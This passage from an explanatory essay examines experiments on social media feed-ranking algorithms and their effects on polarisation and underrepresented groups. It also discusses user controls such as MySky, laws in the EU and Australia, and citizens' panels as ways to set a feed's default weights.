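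Another explanation is that algorithms have lasting effects. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that researchers suspected this in a 2026 study of X. Someone who followed angry accounts because the algorithm recommended them would still see those accounts in a chronological feed. This could explain the result for chronological feeds, but not why reducing posts from like-minded sources had no effect.

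Meta also made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the 2020 election, so the control group was not seeing Facebook's usual feed. If those changes made the feed calmer, they would have reduced the difference the experiments were trying to measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is also easy to miss. The Meta results are strong evidence against large effects from the changes they tested, but they conflict much less with the later trials than the summaries "no effect" and "reduced polarisation" suggest.

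### What the trials measured for underrepresented groups

Researchers chose the values in all these experiments, and most of the outcomes concerned conflict between Democrats and Republicans. The same is true of a Bluesky trial in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The trial assigned 2,000 partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks, including one that gave less weight to politically extreme users.

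Less hostility between parties is probably good for most people, but reducing it can harm minority groups. The prompt for Challenging Stereotypes gives GPT-4o examples of surprising posts, including one in which a Democratic politician rejects reparations for African Americans. That post might make a Republican reader feel warmer towards Democrats while showing a Black reader that both parties reject reparations. The list also includes Trump supporters opposing white supremacists at a rally, so it is not one-sided. But the ranking excludes "niche" posts, including those not relevant to a general American audience, and this could exclude much of what a small community discusses.

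The Jigsaw rankings raise a similar problem. Downrank Toxic subtracts points for toxicity as measured by Perspective, which scores reclaimed slurs as if an outsider had written them. It also subtracts points for moral outrage, which may be a reasonable response to discrimination. Stray and colleagues don't report whose posts each ranking moved down. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts without removing any, partly because of concerns about censorship, one of them told Northeastern University. But they don't report whose posts moved down either, and their model classed nearly a third of political posts as hostile.

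The Challenge's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists a planned analysis by "minority status", meaning women and ethnic minorities. About 65% of the participants were white, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Polarisation fell by 0.026 standard deviations among both white and non-white participants. Trust in people in general rose more among non-white participants (0.11) than among white participants (0.04).

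The most worrying result is for news knowledge, which fell by 0.11 standard deviations among non-white participants and rose by 0.02 among white participants. The fall is just short of significance, but the difference between the groups is significant. Knowledge also fell by 0.15 among people who were not Democrats and rose by 0.05 among Democrats. The overall finding of no effect on knowledge may therefore be an average of gains in some groups and losses in others.

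These differences could also come from the quiz. Each survey used new headlines, and Stray and colleagues do not clearly say whether their survey analysis allowed knowledge to change differently over time in each group. If the later headlines were easier for white participants, that could look like an effect of the feeds. The published comparison also combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and other participants into one group, so it cannot show whether one of these gained while another lost.

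Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups, but they had too few participants to detect any but very large ones. About 15% of their participants were Black, which is roughly 94 people in the main analysis of demotion. In a group that small, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least about 7 degrees, more than three times the average effect.

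No published result from these trials covers an outcome that matters especially to an underrepresented group, such as how much abuse members see aimed at their group or how many people their posts reach. The closest measure is a question in the Challenge about seeing anything on a platform that "affected you negatively", but the researchers merged the answers into the general measure of experience.

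### A trial that would measure them

A better trial would start by asking members of one group which outcomes matter to them. For Black users, these might include how much anti-Black abuse they see (as judged by other Black users), whether they feel welcome enough to keep posting, and how often other participants see posts by Black authors. The researchers would also measure polarisation, satisfaction and time spent for all participants, since a ranking that helps one group could make the feed worse for others.

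The trial would need three feeds: the platform's own, one that ranks posts using the group's values and labels, and one built the same way using those of randomly chosen users. Comparing the first two would show whether the group's ranking helps its members. The third is needed because any carefully built ranking might do better than the platform's. Only a difference between the second and third feeds would show that it matters whose values the ranking uses.

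Sample size is the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, each feed needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

members of the group. For an effect of 0.1, that is about 1,570 people per feed, close to the 1,500 per ranking that the Challenge's organisers planned for. Three feeds would need about 4,700 members. If the group made up 12% of participants and the researchers recruited from the general public, they would need about 39,000 people in total. The Challenge spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or roughly $43 per participant, so recruiting 39,000 would cost about $1.7 million. Measuring the outcomes before the trial would reduce these numbers. Showing that the group gained more than everyone else, by the same 0.1, would take only about 14% more members, because the trial would already include about seven times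 as many other people to compare them with.

Finding enough participants would also be a limit. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to get their sample, and say they nearly exhausted the supply from American market-research firms for a few weeks. Recruiting through community organisations would be much more efficient, although their members may differ from the rest of the group.

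A browser extension changes only what participants see, so it also cannot measure everything that happens to a group's members. Whether strangers harass a woman after she posts depends on what those strangers see, and nearly all of them would be outside the trial. To measure such effects, researchers would have to assign whole communities to different rankings, for example by changing the feed for everyone in some subreddits and no one in others. They would need many communities, because people within one community affect each other.

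Bluesky may be the most practical place to start. Members of the Challenge team are building open-source tools there that let people create their own ranked feeds. The Challenge had to exclude anyone who did less than 30% of their social media use on a computer, but a custom feed can also reach people on their phones. A community that already runs its own feeds, such as Blacksky, could help choose the outcomes to measure. It could also agree in advance which results would end the trial early, such as a clear rise in the abuse its members see.

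## Who should set the weights

Researchers chose the weights in the feed trials, but somebody else has to choose them on a working platform. The default weights matter most because very few people change a setting. The decision could belong to the company, to each user, to a community or independent provider, or to a public body or citizens' panel. These four would bring different values and can change different numbers of people's feeds.

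### The company, and the controls it hands out

Companies set most of these weights today. Blackwell notes that they control a platform's design, rules, data and infrastructure, which lets them change any weight for every user at once. A sympathetic company is the most powerful ally an underrepresented group can have, because it can make abuse less visible to everybody. But the group has no power over the company, which can withdraw the protection whenever its interests change.

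Those interests probably limit companies more than technology does. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) points out that Meta claimed for years that making its apps much safer would break them. Meta then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every American state.

Meta has also begun to give users some say through a tool called Your Algorithm, which was already on Instagram and Threads when Meta brought it to Facebook in October 2026 (24matins, *L’algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes*, 2026). Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) describes the Facebook version, which infers a list of interests from what a person does in the app. The person can add or remove topics, or type a request to a chatbot, and the change applies to both the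 main feed and short videos. If someone marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. A topic that a user adds gets extra weight only for a limited period (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

Threads also lets users change their feed for three days by making a request in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Someone who has not come out may not want to ask publicly for posts about being gay.

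These controls change which topics a feed covers, but posts on one topic can express opposite values. Suppose a trans woman sees ten posts a day about trans people, three of them hostile. If she asks for more and the feed shows twice as many, she will see about six hostile posts a day. If she removes the topic, she loses the seven posts she wanted. A weight on caring or tolerance could separate the two kinds of post, but the list of interests has no such entry. She could ask the chatbot for "fewer cruel posts", but Meta explains the system in terms of interests, so it is unclear what that request would do.

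Other platforms are little better. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, compared the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook and found nine common types. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, Moy concluded that the controls are quite limited and that outsiders know little about how platforms label content or how much the tools change a feed. A company could easily show the effect of its tools by publishing how much of a topic users saw before and after they asked for less of it.

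### MySky and the whole pipeline

MySky, a feed that anyone with a Bluesky account can use, gives the individual much more control. Researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University run it, including Jonathan Stray, who also led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. MySky's settings panel follows the stages of an ordinary recommender system. The numbers below come from screenshots the team published.

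| Stage | What the user can adjust | Setting shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Posts from people the user follows | 30% |
| | Posts those people liked | 20% |
| | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| | Posts popular across the network | 25% |
| Ranking | Engagement (the chance that the user will like, share or comment) | 0.50 |
| | Constructiveness | 0.50 |
| | Politics | 1.0 |
| Final mix | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics | – |

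The source settings may matter most to a small community. Raising one source lowers the others, so the user has to decide which matters more. Suppose 60% of the posts from the people a user follows come from her own small community, and almost none of the popular posts do. With the settings shown, the community's posts from followed accounts make up 18% of all candidates. If she moves the 25 points for popular posts to followed accounts, that rises to 33%. The value-ranking browser extensions could not make this change.

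In the ranking stage, MySky combines the scores into one number, using weights that the user can change. For example, a jab at a politician might score 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a patient explanation scores 0.3 and 0.6. If MySky adds the weighted scores, the default settings rank the jab first, by 0.50 to 0.45. Halving the weight on engagement ranks the explanation first, by 0.38 to 0.30.

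A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how each component affected its position. If a friend's furious post about an injustice ranks low, a user can check whether a low score for constructiveness was responsible. She can reduce the weight on constructiveness, but she cannot change the team's definition of it, which uses much the same qualities as the Challenge's bridging rankings, such as reasoned argument and respect. DiResta and Kramer do not claim that these are the correct values, but a user who wants more tradition or more solidarity has no slider for either. In AT Protocol's *MySky*, Stray says a language-model scorer is coming that would let people describe their ideal feed in their own words.

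Stray also cites the Challenge as evidence that such feeds reduce polarisation, although the ranking that only promoted bridging posts had no significant effect on its own.

Few people use any of this so far. *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August, and the team gave the same figure a month later. Some of them have probably never opened the settings panel. *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months* (Rojas, 2026) puts Threads above 147 million daily users, or about 2,450 for each daily user of MySky. It also reports that Bluesky's monthly active users have fallen by more than half from their peak. Many of the 40 million accounts in Lyall's *40 Million and Rising* are idle, so that total is a poor guide to how many people could benefit from MySky.

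### Feeds and labels from independent providers

Bluesky divides ranking and moderation between separate services. Custom feeds, of which there are now thousands, select and order posts, while labelers only mark them. The company runs the main app, and each user combines it with feeds and labelers. For example, *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024) explains how to make the chronological Following feed the main one and remove the company's Discover feed.

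Because the two jobs are separate, a community can do either one or, like Blacksky, both. A group with good moderators and no programmers can publish labels, and a group that mainly wants to find its own members can run a feed.

GreenSky, a Bluesky feed about climate change, shows how much can depend on one provider. Mother Jones' *Meet the Mayor of GreenSky* profiles its curator, Ketan Joshi, who did not set out to manage all of Bluesky's climate discussion. People apply to have their posts included, and Joshi decides. His rules on ketanjoshi.co exclude misinformation, bigotry, climate denial and advocacy for fossil fuels. These rules draw on expertise to identify false claims about warming, but also on values, because advocating a slower end to fossil fuels is partly a judgement about costs. Bluesky's software also prevents Joshi from adding anyone he has blocked or who has blocked him,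 so a personal quarrel can keep a climate scientist out of the feed.

That much power is tolerable when readers can choose other climate feeds. It is less tolerable in a small language community with one feed and one willing volunteer, where a dissenter who leaves the feed may also lose the community. Running a sophisticated feed is also expensive. Stray estimates that the whole MySky system costs thousands of dollars a month, because it has to process every post on the network, and recommends that most developers use the team's service instead. A poor community that did so would still depend on someone else's computers, even though it chose its own weights.

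The company that runs Bluesky still makes the most important rules, and only it can remove a post from the main app for everyone. EFF describes the network as mostly a single experience on the company's services, though EFF expects the options to grow. Jonathan Bellack of Harvard argued in June 2025 that Bluesky was open about almost everything except how it sets and enforces its community guidelines, and that it was running out of time to let users take part.

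### What users cannot control for themselves

Only personal control lets people who disagree each have what they want. This matters within underrepresented groups too. One Black user may want to hear about every racist incident, while another may need a rest from them. Even if Black users chose the default, it would not suit both.

Setting their own weights takes effort from users, and people tend to neglect their settings, as Barua and colleagues found on YouTube. The people who most need protection may also have the most to adjust, since a platform's defaults are unlikely to fit them. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, welcomes giving people more control over their feeds, but says in SCIMEX's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to become experts at spotting health misinformation to use social media safely. A choice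 between two feeds meets that standard better than a long panel of sliders.

Better design can reduce the effort, but a user's settings would still not change what anyone else sees. Suppose a post mocking a disabled woman would reach 10,000 people. If she hides it, 9,999 will still see it. If she and 299 others in that audience use a labelling service that hides it, 9,700 will. If the company cuts its reach by nine-tenths, only 1,000 will. Hiding the post spares her from reading it, but a stranger who saw it could still recognise her. Hiding posts may even leave her worse off if it keeps her from learning that people are sharing her address.

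Bluesky gives users a little control over what others see. FutureParty's *Bluesky mutes toxicity* describes how users can hide replies and detach their posts from other people's quote posts. Detaching a post helps against a common form of harassment, in which someone with a large following quotes a post to invite abuse. It does not help against screenshots or posts that attack a user without quoting anything.

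Public opinion seems to follow this distinction between one's own feed and everybody else's. Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. For all three, people who thought the material had bad effects on others were less likely to prefer personal settings to platform moderation. People who strongly supported free speech were more likely to. These results help explain why people disagree, but are less useful for settling who should decide. A sample of that size would also include only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so it provides almost no evidence of what the most likely targets want.

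### Central control can change hands

Only central control affects the other 9,999 people. But the targets of abuse may sometimes have reason not to want more of it, because they cannot choose who will exercise it next.

Blackwell recounts how Elon Musk halved X's workforce after buying the company in 2022, including nearly a third of the team responsible for user safety, and restored more than 6,000 banned accounts. Research that Blackwell cites found that the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the following weeks. When Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, it also said it would greatly reduce automatic detection and demotion of posts. Users did not vote on either company's changes. A community with its own labelling service would have kept its labels through both changes, but those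 labels would have protected only its subscribers.

The practitioners in Blackwell's workshops also had doubts about central control as companies now practise it. They ranged from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents, and they described business incentives that conflict with safety and colleagues who felt overburdened and isolated. Practitioners have an interest in bigger safety budgets, just as their employers have one in rapid growth, but the working conditions support their complaint. Blackwell notes that a typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day for low wages, with seconds for each decision. Even a member of the community would find it hard to judge in a few seconds whether a slur is reclaimed.

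Blackwell concludes that moderators should organise across companies to demand better. That could give the public an ally inside the companies, although moderators are no more representative of users than executives are. Blackwell also notes that moderation already penalises marginalised users disproportionately. More central control could therefore remove more of the posts it is supposed to protect, unless the rules and the people judging posts also change.

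### What the law now requires

Governments can limit a company's control over ranking without setting the weights themselves. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways to rank a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a ranking option that does not use *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

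Explaining the main criteria gives users much less than MySky does. A platform can say that it ranks posts by predicted reactions, and that replies count heavily, without publishing the weights or letting anyone change them. The option without profiling also may not be good for minorities. A list of the country's most popular posts would qualify because it is the same for everyone, but a group with 2% of users would rarely see its own posts there. The Act's duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, is more promising for such groups because it covers harm that happens through other people's feeds.

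A user's choice also has little value if the app doesn't save it. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to preserve that choice. Meta said it would appeal.

Australia has built the same idea into legislation. Its Digital Duty of Care Act passed on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users that they can choose their default feed, either personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. The government says this choice is for users over 16 and platforms will have to respect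 it.

The government has not ordered a switch to chronological defaults, although Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026) describes the change that way. The choice determines which accounts supply the posts, and the platform still decides their order (GeekRadar, *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands*, 2026). A company could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement and still offer the second option. The government has announced a 12-month transition and is still consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

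Those rules will have to specify what happens to people who ignore the notification. If only 5% of users respond, the other 95% will get whichever feed the rules set as the default. Most of the experts consulted for *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) would have preferred that recommendations stay off until a user asks for them. Platforms reply that people say they want feeds without algorithms but use them less. Hutchinson accepts that lower use would hurt advertising revenue, but asks whether less scrolling would be bad for anyone else.

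A chronological feed of followed accounts would suit some members of underrepresented groups, because nobody could bury their friends' posts for seeming too angry or too niche. But it is biased toward whoever posts most often, as DiResta and Kramer's article describes. If a user follows 100 accounts, and 95 post once a day while five post 20 times, those five supply 51% of the feed. Users would also have a harder time finding new voices from a small community, because they would see only what the accounts they follow post or repost.

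The Australian law covers more than the choice of feed. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that platforms must find and reduce risks from harmful content and assess those risks in writing every year. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The government's September draft also required services to protect under-18s from content that promotes "hostile ideas about women and gender equality". This requirement could protect girls from abuse that they couldn't stop by changing their own settings. It also writes a value into law, and people will disagree about which ideas are hostile.

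Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The worry is reasonable, because a company facing such a fine has more to lose from leaving up a harmful post than from removing a harmless one. The choice of feed avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a post says, but setting default value weights by law would still raise it. American courts might also strike down such a law, because the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), though it left open how far this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

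### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel could choose defaults with less risk of capture by a company or government. Organisers select ordinary people at random, give them briefing material and access to experts, and have them discuss the question in small groups before they answer it.

Meta has consulted the public several times. In 2022 a consultancy called the Behavioural Insights Team asked about 250 Facebook users from five countries what the company should do about misleading posts on climate change, as the technology journalist Casey Newton reported that year. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying and harassment in closed virtual-reality spaces. These exercises show that a platform can consult people across borders and languages. But Meta chose the questions, could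 ignore the advice it received, and did not ask participants to set the weights of a feed.

Random selection also does little for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, there is a 13% chance that a panel of 100 will include none of its members. A much larger panel would include some, but 82% of its ten-person discussion groups would still have none. Most of the panel would then decide how much abuse the group should tolerate without having talked to any of its members.

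Organisers could fix this by recruiting enough members of the group to seat two at every table, and letting them meet on their own first. The panel would then have to decide how their votes count. If the final vote were weighted back to population shares, a group that makes up 2% of the population would be fully heard in the discussion but have only 2% of the vote. That is defensible for a question such as how much news a feed should contain. But the group's members have far more at stake than everyone else in the weight given to posts that degrade them, so a platform could require that a majority of them also agree before it makes that default more permissive.

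A panel would need concrete options to choose between. A platform could show it the same thousand posts under several sets of weights, with experts' estimates of how much abuse each group's members would see, how many people their posts would reach, and how much time users would spend on the platform. For the panel to be more than advisory, the company would have to commit in advance either to adopt its choice for a fixed period or to publish its reasons for refusing. Users could still change the weights in their own feeds.
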